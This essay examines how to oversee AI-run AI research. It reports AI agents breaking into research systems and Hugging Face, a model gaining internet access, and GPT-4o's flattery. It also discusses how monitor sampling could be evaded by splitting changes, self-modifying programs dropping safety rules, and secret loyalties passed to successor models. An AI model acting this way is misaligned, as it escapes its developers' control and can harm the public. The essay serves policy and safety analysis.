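*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a figure in the private version. The public could not easily have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. Both versions may have been honest, since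 Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. But a threshold is of little use if a company tells the public only that it has not reached the threshold, without saying that it is close or may already have passed it.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' controls have sometimes stopped work.

| When | Company | What it stopped or restricted | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Agents had compromised its research systems and broken into Hugging Face |
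| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model outside more secure systems | Early evidence of "critical" hacking ability under its own rules |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) |

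OpenAI's September report shows that computing power freed by restricting one model can move to others. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions worked if the danger lay in Astra itself, but they did almost nothing to slow research down, because researchers used the chips for other models.

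The summer's pause also allowed useful work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI described further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The company now requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Halting a job still depends on somebody deciding to order it, and OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation after the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

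Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait gives the company time to find hidden faults before the model helps build its successor, when those faults would do more harm. Two weeks may be enough to find a fault that shows up in ordinary use, but it may not be enough to find one like GPT-4o's flattery, which expert testers sensed but could not identify precisely.

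### Who can invoke a control, and who can waive it

In its September report, OpenAI wrote that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", but did not say which people. It matters whether a junior engineer on a night shift can order a halt without first consulting a vice-president. It matters just as much who can lift the halt, and whether that person is also responsible for meeting the release date.

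Most of these controls are promises a company has made to itself. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Anthropic can end it. OpenAI wrote its own definition of "critical", decided in August that Astra might meet it, and chose the restrictions that followed. The companies have made real sacrifices when using these powers, so the controls do matter. But a laboratory that shortens its own waiting period risks mainly its reputation, whereas a medical device manufacturer that departs from its change control plan usually breaks the law.

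Competition tempts AI companies to waive controls. Anthropic argues that if only the more careful companies slow down, the less careful ones may catch up, which could leave everybody less safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). An executive who believes that a rival will not wait can sincerely conclude that waiving a control is responsible. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who is not responsible for keeping up with rivals, either inside the company or, as several proposals recommend, outside it.

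A sensible minimum would be for the company to write down, before training starts, who may stop the work, who may restart it and what evidence they need. It would also record every waiver with a name and a reason. Without these records, anyone investigating a harmful model would face the problem Scott Shambaugh had with MJ Rathbun's instructions, on a far larger scale.

### What outsiders can check

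Anthropic let METR see a great deal of information, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine efforts to make that research safer.

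A committee of British MPs asked for the missing parts of METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share them. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement and independence. METR deserves a fair amount of trust, because it took no payment and has twice criticised Anthropic's reports, but one small organisation is a weak basis for public knowledge of how fast AI is improving itself.

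Governments depend on the companies' cooperation too. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British government's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe as AI development becomes more automated. To show how far this automation has gone, they noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers,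 excluding shares. Faisal (2026) quotes from the letter in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

The letter does not show that the next generation of models will be dangerous, because a lack of evidence that a method will work is not evidence that it will fail. The same methods have so far kept most models fairly well behaved. But a company that hands more of its research to AI is relying on those methods to work in untested conditions, and the company, rather than its critics, should supply the evidence that they will. Anthropic concedes that today's rare faults might become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, and that people might lack the tools to tell whether this was happening.

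## Proposals for dividing authority over AI-run AI research

AI laboratories can withdraw most of the controls they now place on their own research. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes moving some of that authority outside the companies. The article summarises a longer paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Some proposals plan for research in which AI proposes, makes, tests and adopts changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. They argue that industries such as nuclear power and aviation have always assumed that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone to account for it. Self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions. The proposals don't rely on a moratorium, because every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to agree to one, and somebody would have to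 verify that they complied.

### Who may do what

The AI that does the research would work in an isolated environment and could act outside it only through a gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software, not an AI model. It would permit only operations that people have approved in advance, record everything the AI does, and be able to stop any action immediately.

Before a project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse needs a written case and a person's approval. This includes changes to the next model's training process and to the tests used to evaluate it.

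Two AI monitors watch the work. One comes from the same company as the research model and checks every action in advance. The other comes from a different AI company, must approve everything that isn't routine, and checks a sample of the rest. The second monitor reports to an external review panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. Either monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on the external panel can lift the freeze. A person must also approve every successor model.

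The company therefore still sets the goals of its research, but it loses the power to restart work that a monitor has stopped. If its own researchers do the sorting, it also keeps some control over how closely their actions are checked. Researchers who want a project to move quickly have a reason to call an action routine, or to split one large change into many small ones. If they split a change into 20 routine steps and the second monitor samples 5% of routine actions, the chance that it looks at any of them is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Even then, it would see one harmless-looking step. Somebody outside the project should review how the researchers sort the work.

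### One change to the training data

A research model choosing training examples for its successor might find that results on coding tests improve when it removes half of the examples that show an agent asking permission before deleting files. It might then propose removing them.

Ginns and colleagues say who would make the main decisions. The last column of the table applies the principle that whoever holds a power should answer for how they use it.

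| Step | What happens | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Researchers put changes to training data in a tier that needs approval | The researchers and their manager |
| Written case | The lead researcher submits the proposal and says how the successor might behave differently | The lead researcher |
| Second check | The other company's monitor approves the change | That company, if its monitor is faulty; the review panel, if it ignores the monitor's reports |
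| Approval | A named person signs | That person, and the executives who decide how much time approvers get |
| Training | The gateway lets the approved change through and records it | Whoever maintains the gateway |
| Freeze | A monitor sees the half-trained successor deleting files without asking, and stops the run | The monitor's supplier, if it should have stopped the run sooner |
| Restart | A member of the external panel decides whether training may resume | The panel member |
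| Succession | A person decides whether the finished model may replace the old one | That person and the company's executives |

Putting the deleted examples back would be another change to the training process, so the lead researcher would need to make a separate written case for it. The gateway's record would show which examples the first change removed and who approved it. Because a copy of this record stays outside the company, nobody could destroy the evidence as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

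Directors may have to answer for the whole arrangement. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies that deploy self-improving AI could already be held liable under the duty of oversight in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. But directors owe that duty to the company, so it gives little direct help to outsiders harmed by a faulty successor system.

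### Why the company may not lift a freeze

It makes sense to let an automated monitor stop a run but require a person to restart it. The monitor can stop the run within moments, while a person might take hours to understand what has gone wrong. Stopping for a false alarm loses the company some time, but restarting too soon after a real one may cause harm that is impossible to undo.

The monitor should come from outside the company because everyone inside has some interest in meeting the release date. Under this scheme, a monitor could have frozen the evaluation that OpenAI's staff let continue after the June alert, and the staff could not have overruled that decision.

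False alarms could still make the arrangement unworkable. If the research model takes 200,000 actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 20,000, the panel has ten mistaken freezes a day to examine. Its members might leave expensive computers idle for days, or start lifting freezes without looking closely. The panel would need enough experts to cover nights, and a record of how often its decisions turned out to be wrong.

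Approval of successors raises a different problem, which is deciding what counts as one. Approval is the last chance to keep one model's faults from influencing the next, and it involves a person in every cycle. But Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Somebody would have to approve almost five versions a day if each counted as a successor, whereas the company could gradually replace its model without any approval if none did.

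Earlier approvals also can't show whether a new model is safe. Pu and colleagues recommend independent approval and fresh tests after a system has revised its improvement procedure and used the new version. In the example, the tests should cover both whether the successor asks before deleting files and which training examples it would choose for the model after it. Evidence about systems that have gone through this process is still limited.

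### The test against five incidents

Ginns and colleagues tested their structure against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems had already done in experiments. The structure stopped three of the incidents before they took effect, but not the other two.

They deserve credit for choosing incidents that their own scheme could fail to stop. But five cases are too few to show that the scheme would stop 60% of real incidents, and a hypothetical test cannot show how tired reviewers or badly built monitors would perform.

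Such a scheme would probably have the most trouble catching faults that everyone approves in good faith. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did not involve an escape from an isolated environment or any forbidden action. If the written case had described better results with users, and no test had measured flattery, the gateway would have let the change through as approved. The best remaining chance to stop it would have been the approval of the finished model, but OpenAI's own testers had doubts at that stage that they could not explain precisely.

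### Signing without understanding

A person can follow every rule when supervising, correcting and approving an AI's work and still not understand what the resulting change does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work.

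Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, study it, and question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. As a group, they must understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the main results well. If they fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until they can show that they understand it. If they fail repeatedly, their unit can lose the authority to release anything.

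In the training-data case, the auditors might ask how many examples the change removed and why anyone thought the successor would still ask permission. The lead researcher should be able to answer without consulting the model that proposed the change.

The number of audits a company needs depends on the share of its projects, *f*, that would fail one. If auditors choose *n* projects at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance; if one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90. Random audits can therefore reveal that a laboratory is losing its understanding of its work, but they may easily miss a single dangerous project that nobody understood. For changes to training or evaluation, it would be safer to hold a short examination before the approver signs.

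Passing would not prove the change was safe. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do this reliably. An approver can understand exactly which examples the change removes and still be surprised by what the successor learns.

Adding more approvers may not help much. If four people each catch half of all faults and their mistakes are independent, one fault in 16 gets past them all. If each relies on the others and catches only 20%, 41% of faults (0.8<sup>4</sup>) get through, compared with 50% for one careful reviewer. Each approver can also deflect blame after an accident by pointing out that three others signed.

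One way to limit this is to have each person sign for something different, such as the test results or the company's ability to restore the old version. Somebody must still answer for the whole. Bodkin and colleagues assign that duty to whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. They also cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully, so naming one person may improve the review as well as simplify any later inquiry.

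### Why the limits must lie outside the system

The gateway is separate from the research model so that the model cannot change the limits placed on it. For example, a program with a spending limit of $100 a day can raise that limit if it is set in a file the program can edit, but not if the bank enforces it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of this argument. They consider a program with source code *e* that produces its next version, *e*′, as follows:

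*e*′ = *M*(*V*(*f*<sub>*T*</sub>(*e*)))

Here *f*<sub>*T*</sub> simulates the program for at most *T* steps, *V* judges the result, and *M* writes the new code. The argument assumes that:

- the program can recover its complete source code;
- it can work out where each part of the code begins and ends;
- each version computes a complete new program, which then runs in its place;
- the simulator, judge and modifier always finish and give an answer.

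The program also has a storage area whose contents can change without breaking the program. A modifier that tries every possible string there will eventually store the code of any given program, which the next step can then output as the new version. Some series of changes therefore leads to every possible program, including one without the original safety rule. The judge that was supposed to reject such a change is also code that the program can replace. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only something the program cannot write to can protect a safety rule unconditionally.

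The proof shows that being inside the code gives a rule no special protection, but not that every program will eventually discard its rules. The proof uses a judge that accepts everything and a modifier that tries everything. By the paper's own definition, a program's stored judge and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier never touches the safety rule will keep it forever.

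Zhang and colleagues also don't claim that today's language models meet the assumptions. They find no evidence that a model has complete access to its own weights and full power to change them. But an AI that helps to build its successor may not need such access, because it can edit the training data or the tests. The practical case for an outside limit is therefore strong even where the theorem doesn't apply.

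Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is good enough to count as an improvement. The same limit applies to a review panel that follows a fixed procedure. An outside panel can refuse a change it cannot assess, which is valuable, but being outside does not make it better at assessing the change.

### Tighten alone, loosen with a person

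Some changes to a system's limits seem safe enough to allow without approval. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent program that may tighten its own policy without approval but needs a person to approve any change that loosens it. The program can edit only its policy rules, not the software that judges its proposals. It must also predict the effects of each change, or the proposal is closed automatically.

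In one test, the program adjusted how readily it flagged risky actions. On three sets of cases it had not learned from, it missed between 50% and 67% of risky actions before the adjustment and none afterward, with no false alarms. This shows that a system can sometimes improve a safeguard without being allowed to weaken it.

The rule resembles the division of authority over a freeze, where a machine may stop the work but only a person may restart it. It would also have helped with MJ Rathbun, whose instructions could become more combative without anyone approving the change. But small restrictions add up. If a program cuts its own $1,000 spending limit by 5% every night, the limit falls to about $215 after 30 nights. Somebody has to notice that the program has become useless and raise the limit, and a person who gets dozens of such requests a week may start approving all of them.

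It can also be hard to say which direction is stricter. A ban on sending data outside the company could cut off the external panel's copy of the records, even though it looks like a tightening. Uber made its car more reluctant to brake hard, which reduced one danger and increased another. The rule works well for a single number with an obvious safe direction, such as a spending limit. A person should approve changes to training in both directions, because almost any restriction there has side effects.

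### Where routine development ends

Risk tiers sort individual actions, while a threshold would mark the point at which a whole research programme has become dangerous enough to need stronger rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, aims to identify such thresholds with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It says there is still no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

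The institute's definition suggests two tests. A system must improve its architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. An AI that repairs a broken chart in a training report fails the first test. An AI that finds a better way to choose training data passes the first test, but it fails the second if people use the new model only to answer customers' questions. It passes both if the new model goes on to choose the data for the next one.

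The word "meaningfully" is vague enough that a company could treat each 2% gain as routine, even though 35 such gains in a row would double the measure. A threshold should therefore apply to the total change since a fixed starting point, as it does in a good plan for medical software.

Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who worried that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to measure but would be weak evidence of who chooses the experiments. It seems better to use several rough signals to trigger an outside review than to base every decision on one exact number.

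### Keeping people in the research

In 2025, the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster proposed that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments. They call this aim co-improvement and argue that it would be faster and safer than pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement.

If the proposal worked, people would be less likely to approve changes they don't understand. A researcher who had helped choose the training examples would know why the permission requests were there, and might object before anyone wrote a case for removing them. An approver who sees only the finished case has to infer the requests' purpose from a document that the AI may have written.

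But working with AI doesn't guarantee understanding. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't. A laboratory that wanted its people to be real partners in the research would have to measure what they learned as well as what the team produced.

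Partnership may also be hard to sustain if AI does better alone, as Anthropic's agents did in the April 2026 experiment. A company under pressure could keep calling its staff partners while they contributed less each month. Staff would need the authority to refuse a change, which taking part in the discussion doesn't give them. Co-improvement is therefore better as an addition to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's scheme than as a replacement for it.

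### Delay and rivals

Human approval adds proportionally more time as research gets faster. If a new model takes 90 days to build, a ten-day review adds 11% to the time. If AI cuts the building time to ten days, the same review doubles the total. Executives will feel more pressure to shorten the review when the system is changing fastest.

In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) argues that self-improvement is governable only because of delays. In a nuclear reactor, a small share of the neutrons appears seconds or longer after the atoms split, which slows the chain reaction enough for operators to control it. Pesce thinks that delays in AI development likewise give human institutions enough time to keep control, and that these delays are disappearing. The comparison supports keeping some delay, but it doesn't establish how long a company's review should last, which depends on how long it takes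 to find the faults that matter.

A company that accepts the delay may still fear a rival that doesn't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the choice to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. An invented example shows why risk estimates matter so much. Two companies can each start or wait. Each programme that starts has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, in which each company would lose 100 points. A company that starts alone gains 15 points, and the other loses 15.

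| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −25 |
| Company starts | +5 | −19 |

The company does better by starting, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both start and expect to lose 19 points, though both would have done better by waiting. But if each programme has a 30% chance of disaster, a company expects to lose 15 points if it starts alone, 51 if both start, and 45 if only its rival starts. Each company should then wait, even without an agreement. Conitzer argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, so two companies could sincerely disagree about which situation they are in.

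Under the scheme from Ginns and colleagues, routine research can continue at full speed, so a laboratory that adopted it alone would give up less than it would under a moratorium. The second monitor would be harder to accept, because it comes from another AI company, possibly a direct competitor, and would see every important change to the laboratory's training methods. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public, so it would probably not welcome a rival's model into its research. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory would have to be willing or legally required to accept the monitor. Running the monitor on sealed computers under the panel's control might protect the laboratory's secrets, but the panel would then have to keep those secrets too.

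Even a company that complied would find it hard to reassure its rivals. Chen and colleagues find that the technical literature offers no method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself beyond a threshold. The gateway's record could show what passed through the gateway, but not what the company ran on other computers. An inspector would also have to know where the company's chips were and what they were doing, and a company can refuse to show a competitor either unless a government can compel it to.

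## Calls for public control of self-improving AI, and the objections

A government needs legal authority to make an AI company admit inspectors. In 2026 the companies still mostly decided whether a new model could help to build its successor. If they decided badly, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. In the second half of the year, company employees, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, 22 political leaders and a think tank all called for AI development to be limited in some way that no single company controls. They disagreed about who should set the limits and how soon.

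### Who would gain which power

The first call came from inside the industry. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

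On 21 September the political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the Finnish president's website. Six of the 22 leaders were heads of state, and most of the others were prime ministers. None of the 22 was American or Chinese. A week later Brakel replied in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Brakel called the leaders' ideas "excellent first steps" but wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, and to keep the limits until research has made it safe.

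Both company proposals appeared on 30 November. Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies share limits on how far AI may surpass people.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Governments and companies could slow the whole field once the tools exist |
| Leaders' call | Independent evaluators, governments and perhaps a new international institution | Test models before release, share reports of serious incidents, set standards and help verify compliance |
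| Brakel's statement | Governments | Press companies to limit self-improvement now, and oversee them with binding rules |
| Amodei's plan | A US government agency, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Inspect the work, block training or release, and make companies wait |
| OpenAI's limits | AI companies jointly | Agree on a limit, and pass it only after proving their safeguards |

### Amodei's plan for a law

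*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would then examine the model. Evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as its employees.

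The government could block the training, internal use, or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The power to block internal use matters a great deal for self-improving AI, because a model can help build its successor without ever being sold. A regulator that examined only products, as the FDA mostly does, would act too late. The company would still set its research goals, but it would no longer make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

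Amodei also wants a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could still do research with its older models. If it finished a new model every 90 days and the wait was also 90 days, it would always be using its second-newest model for this work.

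That would slow research down without stopping it. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can try to measure computing power, but they would have to argue about whether a risk is "unacceptable". Lifland expects such arguments whatever the law says, but would still rather have a government decide than the companies.

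### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it shared its makers' aims. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

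This requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text before seeing it, and there are *N* pieces, then

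perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At one in two, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The objection seems right. Two models could both score 4 even if only one had learned, through reinforcement learning, to break into computers. A company could also train a model to do badly on the test text without weakening its other abilities. Perplexity could still be one warning sign among several.

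Who judges the safeguards matters at least as much as the measure used. If the companies assess one another, each will have some reason to be strict, because it wants its rivals held back. But they would all profit from raising the limit together, and the public would have no vote on it.

### Why it is dangerous for a few people to have control

Taking power away from a company helps little if the new holder can use AI to escape everyone else's control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep systems running, so any of these groups can stop a coup by refusing. AI that could do their jobs and was loyal to a few people would remove this check.

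Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly insist on AI that obeys the leader alone. Someone might secretly train a loyalty into a model. Or a small group might have sole use of abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, that nobody else could match. The development loop makes a secret loyalty especially dangerous, because a model that helps train its successor could pass the loyalty on. After several generations, investigators might find it very hard to trace the loyalty to the person who planted it.

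Replacing people with AI also makes a plot easier to hide. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of 200 participants does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or 98%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance falls to 18%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a smaller staff is a weaker check even if its members are just as honest.

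Executives at an AI company depend on their researchers. The July letter shows that researchers are willing to speak publicly about the pace of the work, and they can also resign or go to the press. Their influence will shrink as AI takes over more of the research, but for now people still choose most of the problems and step in when agents get stuck. A company also has no army, though it might not need one if its models ran the military's systems.

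Governments have armies, so giving them control of AI carries its own risk. A government that could block any model might block every company except a friendly one, then use that company's AI to replace officials who refused illegal orders. American officials already have some power to block models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to theirs.

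Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and several strong companies are harder to capture than one. But competition also tempts each company to skip precautions. A public body with the final power to stop dangerous work seems the best compromise. A government that ran the research itself would acquire an AI workforce, but an agency that could only refuse permission would not. To prevent favouritism, the agency should have to publish its reasons, hold every company to the same standard and defend its decisions in court. Amodei similarly asks for a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

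Evaluators should also find out whose instructions a model follows, because a model that does everything its owner says could do well on many safety tests and still be ideal for a coup.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half.

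Anthropic does have a lot to gain. Karpf (September 2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It already works with the kind of evaluators the law would require, so that requirement would add little burden. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but outsiders cannot check his motives, and a law should not depend on them.

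Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. The waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model for doing research, and would give weaker rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with them. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits, which Brakel feared governments would grant.

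The charge is therefore unproven, but it is too early to dismiss it, because the plan is only an outline and lobbyists often have the most influence over the details. Important details include who decides what "significantly greater" means, whether small developers are exempt, and whether the agency has enough experts of its own to do without the companies' advice.

In September, Sacks had made a different argument, that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) presents it approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks is right, as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model shows. A company that believes its next step is too dangerous therefore cannot defend the step by pointing out that no law forbids it. But a company that slows down voluntarily binds only itself. In a passage of the November essay quoted by VandeHei and Allen,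 Amodei replies that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) compares outside evaluators with bank inspectors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR could criticise Anthropic's reports but could not punish the company. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by adding a power to block models. If companies' interests distort their judgement, that is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, and an even better reason to regulate them.

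### Should governments work on resilience instead?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on the AI itself. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their priorities are to reform institutions and to build society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

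Resilience has an advantage over any licensing scheme because it doesn't depend on where a hostile agent came from. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour has some protection even if the agent came from a country that signed no agreement or a free model that no agency can withdraw. Resilience also doesn't give a government the power to choose which companies may do research, so it adds little to the danger of a coup. Independent courts and a professional civil service reduce that danger, so institutional reform is also part of the answer to the concern Davidson and his co-authors raise.

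But organisational delays protect people least in the AI laboratories themselves. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, while a laboratory can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that the laboratory is already adapting quickly. Resilience also limits the damage from a bad decision without settling who should have made that decision. It therefore seems sensible to pursue resilience alongside outside control of the laboratories. The two need not be funded from the same budget, since companies could pay for their own inspections.

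### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

A more basic objection is that the self-improving AI these proposals aim to control may not exist. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains have come largely from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Success at these tasks does not show that a model can do everything else needed to improve itself. Salvaggio also cites a technical paper's point that any self-improvement loop relies on an automatic signal in place of a person's judgement. Without new signals from outside, each pass through the loop may add noise.

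Salvaggio also describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from scientists' unpublished papers, asked AI agents to investigate them, and had the scientists grade the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and abandoning an approach that had failed.

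Salvaggio is right that "self" is misleading. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still set the direction, and the system that improves consists of staff, models, computers and data. But this strengthens the case for regulation, because the law can address a company's executives as long as they choose the goals and pay for the computers. If a machine were improving itself alone, it might be hard to say whom a law should address.

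The argument about noise applies only to a closed loop, and the laboratories' loops take in plenty of outside evidence, such as whether code runs and whether customers complain. Progress can also become dangerous before it covers every kind of task, since a machine can check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. The summer's experiment is better evidence that agents lacked research judgement then than that they will still lack it in future, because models have improved quickly since. If Salvaggio is right about the limits, a waiting period will have done relatively little harm, because new models would not have sped up research much anyway.

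### Checking compliance across borders

A law in one country cannot stop research in another. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

Their disagreement depends partly on how long a delay they have in mind. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would postpone automated research by only about two months. The United States could probably accept a delay that short without a treaty, but it could not accept one of several years unless China slowed down as well.

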